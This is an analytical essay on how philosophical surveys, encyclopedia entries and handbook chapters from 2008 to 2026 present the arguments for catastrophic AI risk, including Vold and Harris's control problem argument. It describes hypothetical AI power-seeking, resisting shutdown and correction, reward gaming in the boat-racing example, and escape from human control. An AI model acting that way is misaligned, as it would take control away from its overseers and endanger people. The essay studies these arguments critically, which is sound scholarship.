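# How philosophical surveys and reference works present the arguments for catastrophic AI risk

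## What philosophical surveys of AI risk are, and the terms they share

A philosophical survey of AI risk is an article, encyclopedia entry or handbook chapter that explains and tests the arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe, for readers new to the debate. The worry dates back to at least 1863, when Samuel Butler wrote that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world. In 1951, Alan Turing warned that we should expect them to take control. Academics then mostly neglected the subject, though filmmakers took it up. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris 2021) attributes the revival of interest partly to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which transformed game-playing, speech recognition and image generation.

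The literature has since grown very fast. Vincent Müller, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, thinks more has probably appeared on the topic since early 2020 than before then. Few newcomers will read more than a small part of it, so a few overviews matter a good deal.

### Who writes them, and for whom

*Philosophy Compass* is an online-only journal published by Wiley. According to Rutgers University, it carries peer-reviewed surveys of current research from across philosophy, for both specialists and non-specialists. The University of Iowa Libraries recommend it to researchers, teaching faculty and advanced students. The surveys need not be neutral. The journal's description, reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online, encourages authors to present their "unique vision" of a topic and adds that "controversy is not discouraged".

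Journals do not usually update articles after publication, so articles on AI risk quickly become dated. *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 journal survey of arguments for catastrophic risk by Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, includes a footnote citing a January 2024 forecast of human-level AI in 2032 from the forecasting site Metaculus.

Edward Zalta designed the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* in the 1990s as a "dynamic reference work", free to read online, whose authors keep their own entries current. According to Quartz's *This free online encyclopedia has achieved what Wikipedia can only dream of*, subject editors pick the topics and invite qualified philosophers to write on them. An editorial board then referees every new entry and every substantive update before publication, according to the encyclopedia itself. Authors and subject editors are unpaid. RealKM (2016) reports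 that each author must submit an updated entry within four years, or earlier if research has moved on significantly, but that some entries still take a long time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also archives a fixed edition every quarter, so scholars can cite the text as it stood on a given date. For AI risk, this lets readers compare the first version of Müller's entry, from early 2020, with the rewritten version from early 2026. In its *Guidelines and Policies for Entry Content*, the encyclopedia asks authors to write for professionals, students and anyone else with an interest, and to concentrate on issues and arguments rather than personalities. Stanford News (2015) reported that it received more than a million hits a week and that its users included librarians and military officials.

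The *Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, which published an entry on the ethics of AI by John-Stewart Gordon and Sven Nyholm in 2021, is deliberately written at a less advanced level. Its articles usually have 8,000 to 15,000 words, and its *Guidelines for Authors* remind contributors that professional researchers are not the intended audience. The guidelines also forbid the words "recent", "now" and "currently" because they will probably no longer apply in seventy-five years, a rule that is hard to follow when writing about AI.

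For a handbook, an editor recruits specialists to write chapters that together cover a field. Vold and Harris wrote theirs for the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*, edited by Carissa Véliz, and can refer readers to other chapters for autonomous weapons and the problem of giving machines human values. They thank two anonymous reviewers, so this chapter at least had outside review, though practice elsewhere may differ. A printed chapter changes only if the publisher brings out a new edition. Similar chapters appeared earlier in edited collections, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) and Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's in *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012).

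The people who survey the debate in all these venues also take part in it. Müller co-wrote one of the objections his entry reports. Bales has published against one of the arguments his survey covers, and his co-author Kirk-Giannini held a fellowship in 2023 at the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Vold and Harris thank colleagues at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Editors want experts, who have usually taken a position. Peer review makes a survey more likely to be competent and fair to its sources, but it does not show that the profession shares the author's verdict.

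### The argument in outline

Most of the arguments have the same basic structure: AI systems become very capable, some of them have goals that conflict with ours, they pursue those goals effectively, and people are harmed on a global scale.

Müller describes the risk in two steps: AI surpasses human intelligence and escapes human control, and this then creates a significant probability of massive negative consequences, including extinction. He notes that optimists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accept the first step but expect things to go well. An argument for catastrophe therefore needs, besides great capability, a reason to expect a conflict of goals and a reason to think that people would fail to prevent or contain it.

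The surveys divide the arguments differently. Vold and Harris write out a chain of numbered premises, which they call the control problem argument, while Bales and colleagues treat power-seeking and the intelligence explosion (rapid, self-reinforcing improvement once AI systems contribute to AI research) as two separate arguments. Both surveys reject the Hollywood version of AI risk. The arguments can apply to a system that is not conscious and does not hate anybody.

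The surveys are also modest about what such an argument could prove. There is no record of an AI system wiping out a species, so there is no frequency from which to calculate a risk. Vold and Harris decline to assign probabilities and examine the theoretical case instead. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that their conclusion is plausible, not that it is certain or even highly probable.

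### The shared vocabulary

Bales and colleagues define catastrophic risk broadly, as a risk of globally devastating harm or of a threat to human existence, autonomy or potential. A pandemic that killed a large share of the world's population would qualify. Self-driving cars have already killed pedestrians, but those deaths, though tragic, are on far too small a scale to count.

Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the field's vocabulary, places it on two scales, scope (how many people an event affects) and severity (how badly it affects them). An existential catastrophe is at the far end of both because it affects all or almost all future generations and either kills people or permanently ruins their lives. Vold and Harris's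 clearest example is an asteroid like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Writers differ on exactly what counts as existential. Some include the collapse of civilisation, and some include suffering on an astronomical scale. Vold and Harris found only one author who restricts the term to extinction, although they mostly discuss extinction themselves because it is the least controversial case. A catastrophic event need not be existential. If an AI disaster killed a billion people and the survivors rebuilt within a century, Bales and colleagues could call it catastrophic, but it would not be existential on Bostrom's scales.

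Vold and Harris distinguish direct from indirect existential risks. A gamma-ray burst that struck the whole planet would kill everyone directly. Nuclear war is an indirect risk because it probably would not kill everyone outright, but it could leave so much land uninhabitable that the survivors would die out over the following years from lack of food and other essentials.

Misalignment means that an AI system has goals or behaves in ways its designers did not intend. The standard example is a system trained to play a boat-racing video game. Its designers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for scoring points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in. The system learned to steer the boat in circles and collect points indefinitely, without winning. The failure came from the designers' choice of reward rather than from a malfunction.

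A superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, does not qualify because it could only play Go. A system that outclassed the best humans by a similar margin in physics, engineering, finance and persuasion would come close. Bales and colleagues suggest "supercapability" as a better word, since the argument depends on whether a system is very good at the tasks that bring power, which we can ask without settling what intelligence is.

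The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. A final goal is whatever a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's famous example is a superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The thesis implies that such a machine is possible, but leaves open how likely anyone is to build one. Vold and Harris word the thesis more strongly than Bostrom does. They call intelligence and goals "logically independent", while he writes that "more or less any" level of intelligence can go with "more or less any" goal.

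The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that certain subgoals help with a wide range of final goals. Bales and colleagues imagine an AI system that aims only to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or buy more computing power. Money would also help a system with quite different aims, and so would staying switched on. The claim covers "a wide range" of goals rather than all of them because there are exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to do nothing.

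The surveys define the instrumental convergence thesis differently. Bales and colleagues define it as the claim that certain subgoals would be useful, while Vold and Harris define it as the prediction that almost any intelligent system is likely to converge on them. Getting from the first claim to the second requires assuming that the system has goals and is competent enough, and inclined, to take the means to them.

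This prediction describes power-seeking, in which an AI system acquires resources or influence, or resists shutdown and correction, as a means to its goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, a highly capable system could have no concern for people. Instrumental convergence is supposed to explain why such a system might get in their way even so. The paperclip machine, for example, is not hostile to humanity, but it could use the materials that humans need to live to make paperclips.

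### Accidents, misuse and structure

An AI catastrophe could also begin with human intentions, or with a situation that nobody intended. In 2019, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed dividing AI risks into accident, misuse and structural risks, and Vold and Harris organise their chapter around this division.

Accident risks arise when a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. They include all the power-seeking scenarios. The word "accident" can mislead because it suggests a malfunction, but the systems in these scenarios may be pursuing the wrong goal very effectively.

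Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. For example, someone might instruct a capable system to invent a deadly airborne virus, and the system might comply. The system's goals already match its user's, so aligning it better with the user would not prevent the harm.

Structural risks arise when AI changes the conditions under which people and states make decisions. Competition between developers is the main example. Bostrom describes a team in a close race that would have to pause to install safety controls, and would probably lose its lead to a rival that did not pause. Each team therefore has a reason to skimp on safety, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. AI could also upset the military balance. Nuclear deterrence depends partly on submarines that an enemy cannot find, and AI-assisted surveillance might find them. A frightened government would have a motive to strike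 first if it believed its adversary had such a system, even if the system did not exist.

The categories are based on causes, and a single disaster can have several. For example, a race that displaces safety work makes accidents more likely. Vold and Harris also discuss a scenario from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, in which armed drones somehow learn to operate without their human controllers and go on a rampage. They observe that the category depends on how this happens. The case is misuse if someone hacked the drones and an accident if they malfunctioned.

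The surveys cover the three categories unevenly. Vold and Harris discuss them all but give accidents the most space, because losing control of an intelligent machine is a danger that AI introduced, whereas arms races and weapons have precedents in the nuclear age. Bales and colleagues set misuse aside and concentrate on risks intrinsic to certain kinds of AI system. They use competition mainly to explain why developers might release a system despite its dangers and why a lasting halt to AI progress is unlikely. They say the risks they omit may be just as large, and Kirk-Giannini told Rutgers University that intentional use of AI to cause widespread harm, for instance in a military conflict, also needs attention. A reader who finds power-seeking improbable after reading their survey therefore can't infer that an AI catastrophe is improbable.

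Müller thinks the ethics of AI should not be framed entirely in terms of risk, partly because some of the harm is already happening and partly because some ethical considerations have nothing to do with consequences. One of the ten parts of his main discussion covers superintelligence and existential risk together, and the others cover topics such as privacy, bias and employment.

### The works and their questions

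The main works therefore address questions of very different breadth. The publication year of Vold and Harris's chapter is uncertain. The preprint is dated 2021, and later authors cite it that way, but the bibliography of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry dates other chapters of the same handbook to 2022.

| Year | Authors | Venue | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | Chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* | How could AI raise or lower global risk? |
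| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Salamon | Chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* | What is the evidence for an intelligence explosion, and what would one mean for us? |
| 2020 | Müller | Stanford encyclopedia entry, first version | What ethical problems do AI and robotics raise? |
| 2021 | Gordon and Nyholm | Internet encyclopedia entry | What are the main ethical questions about AI? |
| 2021 | Vold and Harris | *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* | How could AI pose an existential risk, and where are the arguments weak? |
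| 2024 | Bales and colleagues | *Philosophy Compass* | Do power-seeking and an intelligence explosion make an AI catastrophe plausible? |
| 2026 | Müller | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, rewritten entry | What impact should AI and robotics have? |

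## The first reference chapters and surveys, 2008 to 2015

Before 2008, there were almost no overviews of catastrophic AI risk for newcomers to read. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, calls most thinking about human-level AI before 2000 "extremely speculative". When Eliezer Yudkowsky searched for earlier work while drafting a chapter on AI risk, he found mainly short, nontechnical papers whose only major shared reference was Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. He wrote that there were no major works to cite as of January 2006 (Yudkowsky 2006). The first overviews therefore had to supply much of the argument themselves.

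### An overview without a literature

Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He wrote the chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic in which 25 experts covered dangers such as nuclear war, global warming and biological weapons. He told readers that he was giving his own conclusions and supporting them as best he could.

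The chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), is mostly about how people go wrong when they think about AI. Yudkowsky's first worry is anthropomorphism. Humans evolved to predict other humans, who all have much the same brain, but the range of possible minds is vastly wider. He thinks two AI designs could differ more than a person differs from a petunia. He cites an experiment in which Barrett and Keil told subjects stories about Uncomp, a computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth. The subjects still tended to picture it with human limits.

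Yudkowsky then attacks an inference he calls the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it doesn't follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because nobody has shown that it would have that goal. The arguments "AI could wipe us out, so we should not build it" and "AI could cure diseases, so we should build it" have the same gap. Yudkowsky claims that a powerful system will steer the world towards some target, and that we have no reason to expect a target we would like unless someone knows how to choose it. He called the knowledge needed to do that "Friendly AI". He doesn't claim that AI systems in general will attack people.

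Attempts at Friendly AI could fail in two ways. A philosophical failure means building the wrong thing, such as a machine programmed to impose its designer's favourite political system. A technical failure means that the code does not do what its programmers think it does. Yudkowsky illustrates technical failure with a story, which he says may be apocryphal, about a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. Researchers trained it on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and the forest pictures on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

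He worries that the same thing could happen on a much larger scale. A system trained to produce human smiles might behave well while it is weak, because pleasing people is the only way it can get smiles. Once it is powerful enough, it might cover the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

The last main step concerns speed. Yudkowsky compares an AI system improving itself to the nuclear pile that physicists ran in Chicago in 1942. The pile's behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. When *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. A small difference in the equivalent number for AI could decide whether progress stops. If each improvement leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, one initial improvement produces a chain of 1/(1 − 0.9994), or about 1,670 improvements, and then progress stops. At 1.0006, the expected chain has no limit.

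This explains how a steady build-up could end in a sudden jump. It gives no reason to think AI research is near such a threshold, or that *k* would stay constant as the easy improvements ran out. Yudkowsky admits he can't do a precise calculation from a confirmed theory, but he still judges sharp jumps more likely than not. He concludes that the first very powerful AI may determine everything that follows, so it has to be Friendly.

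Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2008), a blog post, called the AI chapter probably the most important in the collection but found some of its claims about how fast an AI could take over the world implausible. The reviewer still accepted the conclusion, since the argument requires only that whoever gets there first has an advantage. I think the speed matters more than that, because Yudkowsky says that if no sharp jumps occur, people could switch to making most AI systems Friendly, without having to get the first one right.

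The chapter is almost entirely about accidents, with little on misuse. Yudkowsky argues at length against only one person, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, whose proposal to train machines to love human happiness is the source of the smiling faces example. Hibbard disputed the comparison with the tank story, and Yudkowsky mentions this objection in a footnote.

### Advocates and sceptics in one volume

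Philosophers began to take up the subject soon afterwards. In *Can intelligence explode?*, Hutter (2012) calls David Chalmers's 2010 article the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the singularity in a respected philosophy journal. In 2012 Springer published *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, with a chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of MIRI near the front.

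Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) start from the possibility that humans will create human-level AI this century. They ask how likely an intelligence explosion would then be and what consequences it would have. An earlier abstract with the same title, Salamon and Bostrom's *The Intelligence Explosion* (2011), divided the work into three parts: the assumptions that would make an explosion plausible, the empirical evidence for them, and why an explosion would matter.

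This is closer to an ordinary academic review than Yudkowsky's chapter, because it separates the assumptions from the evidence for them. It is also narrower, because it doesn't cover a world that gradually hands over its decisions to machines without an intelligence explosion.

The editors printed short replies after most of the chapters. The economist Robin Hanson, who replied to Muehlhauser and Salamon, has suggested that human-level AI might make the economy double in months instead of years, but he expects something like another Industrial Revolution rather than a catastrophe. Peter Bishop replied to *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel 2012) that development was probable but explosive development was anyone's guess. He compared arguing about the rate to asking how many angels can stand on the head of a pin.

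A part called "Skepticism" takes up about a third of the book. In it, Theodore Modis argued that the singularity cannot happen, and Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti wrote about the hypothesis that progress will slow down. Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello called belief in the singularity "fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith and has no place in science or engineering. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman reported on an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence panel whose members were sceptical overall but thought more research would be valuable.

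The advocates could reply to the sceptics, and all six sceptical chapters have at least one reply. Yudkowsky answered Plebe and Perconti, Ray Kurzweil answered Modis, and Vernor Vinge, the novelist who popularised the idea of a singularity, wrote three replies. Readers could therefore see a real dispute, which they could not in Yudkowsky's earlier chapter. But the dispute was mainly about whether a singularity would happen. Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Yampolskiy and others who already took the danger seriously wrote the main chapters on what goals a superintelligent machine would have, and their critics had only a few pages each.

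### One ethical problem among several

*The Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* brought the subject to a different audience with a nineteen-page chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2014). The chapter covers both the harm that machines might do and the moral status of the machines themselves. According to MIRI's *New chapter in Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the first section deals with the near future of AI and the second with keeping AI safe as it approaches human intelligence.

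The near-term section raises concerns that recur in later debates about algorithms. Bostrom and Yudkowsky want software that takes over social decisions to be transparent, predictable, open to audit and hard to corrupt, and they want someone to be responsible when it goes wrong. They point out that a bureaucrat may prefer to leave a bad automated decision in place, because anyone who overrides the system can be blamed for the result.

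General intelligence makes prediction harder. The programmers of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, could predict that it would try to win, but not which moves it would make. If they could have predicted its moves, it would have played no better than they did. A designer of a more general system likewise can't check each action in advance and has to rely on the system's goals.

The chapter presents this as a continuation of ordinary engineering ethics, which makes it the easiest of the early works for a sceptic to accept. The drawback is that catastrophe gets only part of a short chapter. A reader who searched the 2011 draft found no matches even for "friendly", Yudkowsky's favourite term (*LINK: Bostrom & Yudkowsky*).

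### The case for concern in 2015

Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy wrote the first large survey, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), to give newcomers and veterans an overview of the field. It runs to 33 pages in the physics journal *Physica Scripta*, and an earlier version had more than 250 references, according to its announcement. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains. Sotala and Yampolskiy count a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more, a more exact threshold than the one Bales and colleagues later used.

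They give two routes by which AGIs could become powerful. The first is gradual. Employers automate work whenever machines do it more cheaply or better, and AGIs should eventually do most jobs better than people. As society comes to depend on AGIs, they make more and more of the decisions, until they are very difficult to replace even if they stop obeying.

The second route is sudden, and could happen in three ways:

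- **Spare hardware:** by the time someone writes the software for an AGI, there may be enough cheap computing power to run thousands or millions of copies.
- **Faster hardware:** AGIs may design faster computers, which let them design the next generation sooner.
- **Better software:** AGIs may set off an intelligence explosion.

Neither route leads to catastrophe unless the AGIs also act against human interests. Sotala and Yampolskiy add the premise that indifference would be enough to make them do so. They support it with the instrumental convergence thesis and the difficulty of writing down what people value. A machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted things that were easy to provide. Getting most values right might not prevent a bad outcome either. In Yudkowsky's example, an AGI that lacks only the value of novelty fills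 the solar system with minds that have the same excellent experience over and over.

Like Vold and Harris later, Sotala and Yampolskiy state instrumental convergence as a prediction that AGIs "will" tend to acquire resources, even by breaking into other machines. But they apply it only to AGIs that understand the relevant economic principles and want to act efficiently, and whether people would build such AGIs is a separate question.

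Sotala and Yampolskiy also warn that slow progress could suddenly become fast. If AGIs did their share of the research almost instantly, the remaining human work would set the pace, and halving the human share would at most double the speed. They say that going from 50% human work to 1% could make development ninety-nine times faster, but that is the gain over research done entirely by people. The figure should be fifty times as fast, since one-fiftieth of the human work remains, though the warning doesn't depend on the exact number.

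### What to do about it

Most of the survey is about responses, which Sotala and Yampolskiy sort into three classes. Societal proposals include regulating research, giving it up, integrating AGIs into society, merging humans with machines, and doing nothing. External constraints limit what an AGI can do, for example by confining it. Internal constraints make it safe by design, for example by having it learn human values.

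They favour proposals from all three classes. For the medium term they prefer regulation, merging with machines, confinement, "Oracle AI" (a system that only answers questions) and deliberate weaknesses in an AGI's motivation. For the long term they prefer value learning and human-like designs. They also insist that a solution must cover most or nearly all AGIs, since one safe system does not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one.

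The sceptics appear under "do nothing". Some think AGI is too far off to worry about. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called worrying about it an "imprudent pastime" that distracts from more immediate threats. Blay Whitby observed that the most intelligent people have not consistently gained the most authority. David Deutsch argued that human minds are already universal reasoners, so a computer could at best speed up some of the work. These objections differ, and several deny that there is a serious risk, but filing them as responses to the risk makes them look like proposals for inaction.

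Sotala and Yampolskiy answer the first group by comparing AGI with asteroids. Even if an asteroid threatened civilisation once every hundred thousand years, the chance in the next century would be under 0.1%, and people still consider the problem worth studying. Sotala and Yampolskiy think AGI this century is considerably more likely than that. This is a good reason to fund some research, but it doesn't show that an AGI catastrophe is likely, because they compare the probability of an asteroid disaster with the probability that AGI will be developed.

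The survey mentions that owners of AGIs might use them to seize wealth or power, but focuses on unintended behaviour. In a later paper, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger argue that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of AI capability, and say their classification identified several new risks.

### The surveyors and their cause

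All four works had at least one author who listed MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, as an affiliation. The institute was not a neutral observer, since it aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, according to Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues' *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Bostrom edited the book in which Yudkowsky's chapter appeared, co-wrote the 2011 abstract with Salamon, and co-wrote the Cambridge chapter with Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser was a third author on an early version of the 2015 survey, Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser's *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*.

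Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter and Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey also shared early readers on LessWrong, an online forum where Yudkowsky's ideas were well known. Muehlhauser asked for comments there in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, ‘Intelligence Explosion’* while the chapter was under peer review, and many of the forum's users commented on drafts of the survey.

The four works are therefore not independent assessments, even when they agree. That does not make their arguments wrong, and in 2008 few people outside this circle knew the subject well enough to write about it. The works also differ in how much they argue a case. Yudkowsky was open about doing so, although he also announced his chapter as "the new standard introductory material on Friendly AI". Sotala and Yampolskiy come closest to a neutral survey when they compare responses, where they criticise proposals from their own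 side. They are much less neutral about whether the risk is real. Yampolskiy later surveyed the doubters directly in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which ends with suggestions for reducing their scepticism.

### *Superintelligence* and its reception

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, too late for Sotala and Yampolskiy to use properly. In a footnote, they call it an important work that discusses many of the same proposals and adds some new ones.

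Bostrom's book moved the argument away from the forecasts that sceptics had attacked in 2012. *Singularity Hypotheses* had described an "Argument from Acceleration", which extends past trends in computing and economics into the future. Bostrom's opening chapter, *Past developments and present capabilities*, mentions the historical pattern of ever faster growth but puts little weight on it, and says that the book is not about "the singularity". Proof that exponential trends always level off would therefore leave most of his argument unaffected.

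Academic reviewers took Bostrom's *Superintelligence* seriously. Brundage (2015) reviewed it favourably in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, published in the journal *Futures*. Goertzel (2015) called it "celebrated" and examined its arguments at length alongside Yudkowsky's. He read Bostrom as saying that governments should regulate advanced AI heavily and perhaps restrict it to a small group of approved researchers. Goertzel was chairman of an AI company, Novamente, and had co-written a 2012 chapter arguing that an intelligence explosion was probable, so he already accepted that very powerful AI was possible.

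The subject also became well known outside universities. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, an online introduction, lists Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Stuart Russell among those who voiced concern, and reports that Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on the danger. Their support made the topic harder to ignore, though of the four only Russell was an AI researcher.

Bostrom's book was a practical starting point for later surveys. Many of its ideas were already in print, but they were scattered across chapters, conference papers and websites. Yudkowsky had described a machine that neither hates nor loves you but can use your atoms for something else, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued for instrumental convergence. Bostrom collected these ideas in a book from a university press and gave the main claims names and definitions that a critic could quote. Vold and Harris could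 then take the orthogonality thesis from him and test it as a premise.

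## The control problem argument in the Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics (2021)

Bostrom had named and defined the main claims, but Vold and Harris found that hardly anyone had written out the argument connecting them. The closest attempts they knew of were a 2010 article by David Chalmers and a 2015 article by John Danaher. They drew on these articles and on books by Bostrom and Stuart Russell to write their own version, which they call the control problem argument.

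Vold later said in the Future of Life Institute's profile *Karina Vold* that she and Harris hoped university teachers would use the chapter in class. They wrote it in 2019, when academics "still needed some convincing" that AI could pose an existential risk. Its examples therefore come from the AlphaGo years, although one library catalogue dates the printed version to 2024.

The argument has four premises (P) and three conclusions (C):

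- **P1.** It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over every other form of intelligence.
- **P2.** If an AI system has a decisive strategic advantage over humans, we may be unable to control it.
- **C1.** So it is possible to build an AI system that we cannot control (from P1 and P2).
- **P3.** An AI system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals (the orthogonality thesis).
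- **C2.** So it is possible to build an AI system that we cannot control and whose goals conflict with human values (from C1 and P3).
- **P4.** AI systems are likely to converge on certain subgoals that are bad for humans (from the instrumental convergence thesis).
- **C3.** So AI systems that threaten humanity's existence are possible to build (from C2 and P4).

Vold and Harris admit that others might dispute this reconstruction. Its advantage is that a critic can point to the exact step that fails.

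### Losing control

Bostrom's phrase "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that how big a lead this takes depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Vold and Harris say in a footnote that they use the phrase differently. They seem to mean ability well above the human level in some relevant domains.

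In Bostrom's sense, P2 is almost true by definition, because people can't control a machine that is able to take over the world. But P1 is then hard to establish, because it requires that a machine could get that far ahead. In Vold and Harris's sense, P1 is much easier to accept. For example, someone could build a program that trades shares far better than any human trader. But P2 is then doubtful, since the firm that owns the program can switch it off. The argument has to use the same sense in both premises. C1 doesn't follow if a reader accepts P1 because machines already beat us at particular tasks, but accepts P2 because nobody could control a machine capable of world domination.

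The traditional argument for P1 is that AI could undergo an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than humans at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could do the same. Vold and Harris think the process might start with a more modest system, such as a narrow one that is very good at the relevant work and able to change things in the real world. They mention AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that improved by playing games against itself, but grant that it could never start an explosion.

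Vold and Harris argue that a system able to improve itself would have reason to do so, because better reasoning helps with almost any goal. Self-improvement is therefore one of the subgoals that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. So the thesis supports P1 as well as P4, and both premises would be weaker if it were false.

Vold and Harris also report the deep learning researcher Yoshua Bengio's speculation that every kind of intelligence may run into a "wall" of growing complexity, which might partly explain why animals with bigger brains than ours are not more intelligent. Chalmers listed further obstacles, such as a system's lack of motive or resources. Vold and Harris conclude that an intelligence explosion is neither inevitable nor impossible, which is enough for P1 because P1 is only about what is possible.

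To support P2, Vold and Harris borrow a comparison from Bostrom and Russell. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, because we are more intelligent, and a superintelligent machine might have the same power over us. Vold and Harris add that advanced systems are hard to understand and predict. In its match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo made successful moves that neither its engineers nor Go experts had foreseen.

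Neither the gorilla comparison nor the AlphaGo example is conclusive. People will design AI systems and can test them before using them, whereas gorillas did not design humans or choose our goals. AlphaGo's moves were surprising, but its engineers could have stopped the program at any time. Unpredictability becomes dangerous when a system can do serious damage before anyone has time to intervene, so the danger depends largely on what its owners connect it to.

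Vold and Harris make a similar point about more recent versions of the argument, which don't rely on an intelligence explosion. People have their own reasons to keep improving AI, so a system would not need a drive to improve itself. It might not need to be superintelligent either, if its owners let it run something critical such as stock markets or military decisions. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, mentions several writers who think the arguments have "drifted" over time, but he mostly disagrees. He thinks the basic idea has always been that powerful artificial agents with bad objectives might have an incentive to disempower people, and that it never depended on a sudden jump in ability.

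P1 is easier to believe if it doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, but anyone who relies on narrow systems instead has to explain how the damage from those systems would become existential. A system that controlled the stock market, for example, could ruin many people without endangering the species.

### Intelligence and goals

C2 takes the argument from powerful machines to dangerous ones. Vold and Harris say that it follows "by conjunction" from C1 and P3. This inference is not valid in general, because two things can each be possible without being possible together. For example, a coin can land heads and can land tails, but not both on the same toss. Let ◇ mean "it is possible that", *U* that someone builds an AI system nobody can control, and *M* that this system has goals that conflict with human values. Then ◇*U* and ◇*M* do not entail ◇(*U* ∧ *M*).

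The orthogonality thesis is supposed to close this gap. If a system escapes control because it is so intelligent, and that much intelligence can be combined with any goal, then an uncontrollable system could have terrible goals without contradiction.

This establishes C2 if "possible" just means free of contradiction, but "possible to build" suggests more. A spider the size of a horse involves no contradiction, yet no breeder could produce one. In *The Superintelligent Will*, where he first set out the thesis, Bostrom (2012) explained in a footnote that it is about logical possibility, and that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal or one that respects humans. So we can't tell from logic alone whether engineers could build a malign superintelligence, or a benevolent one.

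The practical case for C2 has to come from facts about how people build AI. Bostrom thinks it would probably be easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi than one with the goal of promoting human welfare. Designers also often fail to specify what they want, as Vold and Harris show when they discuss alignment. And someone who could build an uncontrollable system could presumably give it a bad goal on purpose. So C2 is credible as a practical claim if C1 is, but the orthogonality thesis adds little to this case because it only rules out the objection that a very intelligent machine would have to be good.

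Several critics have made that objection, usually in response to stories like one of Russell's, in which people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. The machine invents a catalyst that does this very quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere and everybody slowly suffocates.

Richard Loosemore, Goertzel's co-author in *Singularity Hypotheses*, called this way of thinking the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the idea of a brilliant machine with such a narrow view is nearly self-refuting. Michael Chorost, writing in *Slate*, responded to Bostrom's picture of an AI system that covers the Earth in solar panels. He argued that by the time a machine could imagine doing this, it would know that doing so was wrong. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued that a superintelligence would be better than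 us at moral thinking, and therefore benevolent.

Vold and Harris reply with the orthogonality thesis, and support it with David Hume's point that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". A machine may never arrive at any moral truths, however many facts it knows. They cite Bostrom for this, but in *The Superintelligent Will* he uses a different idea of Hume's, that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom's version is the better answer to Chorost, because a machine could know that suffocating people is wrong and still have no desire to avoid it.

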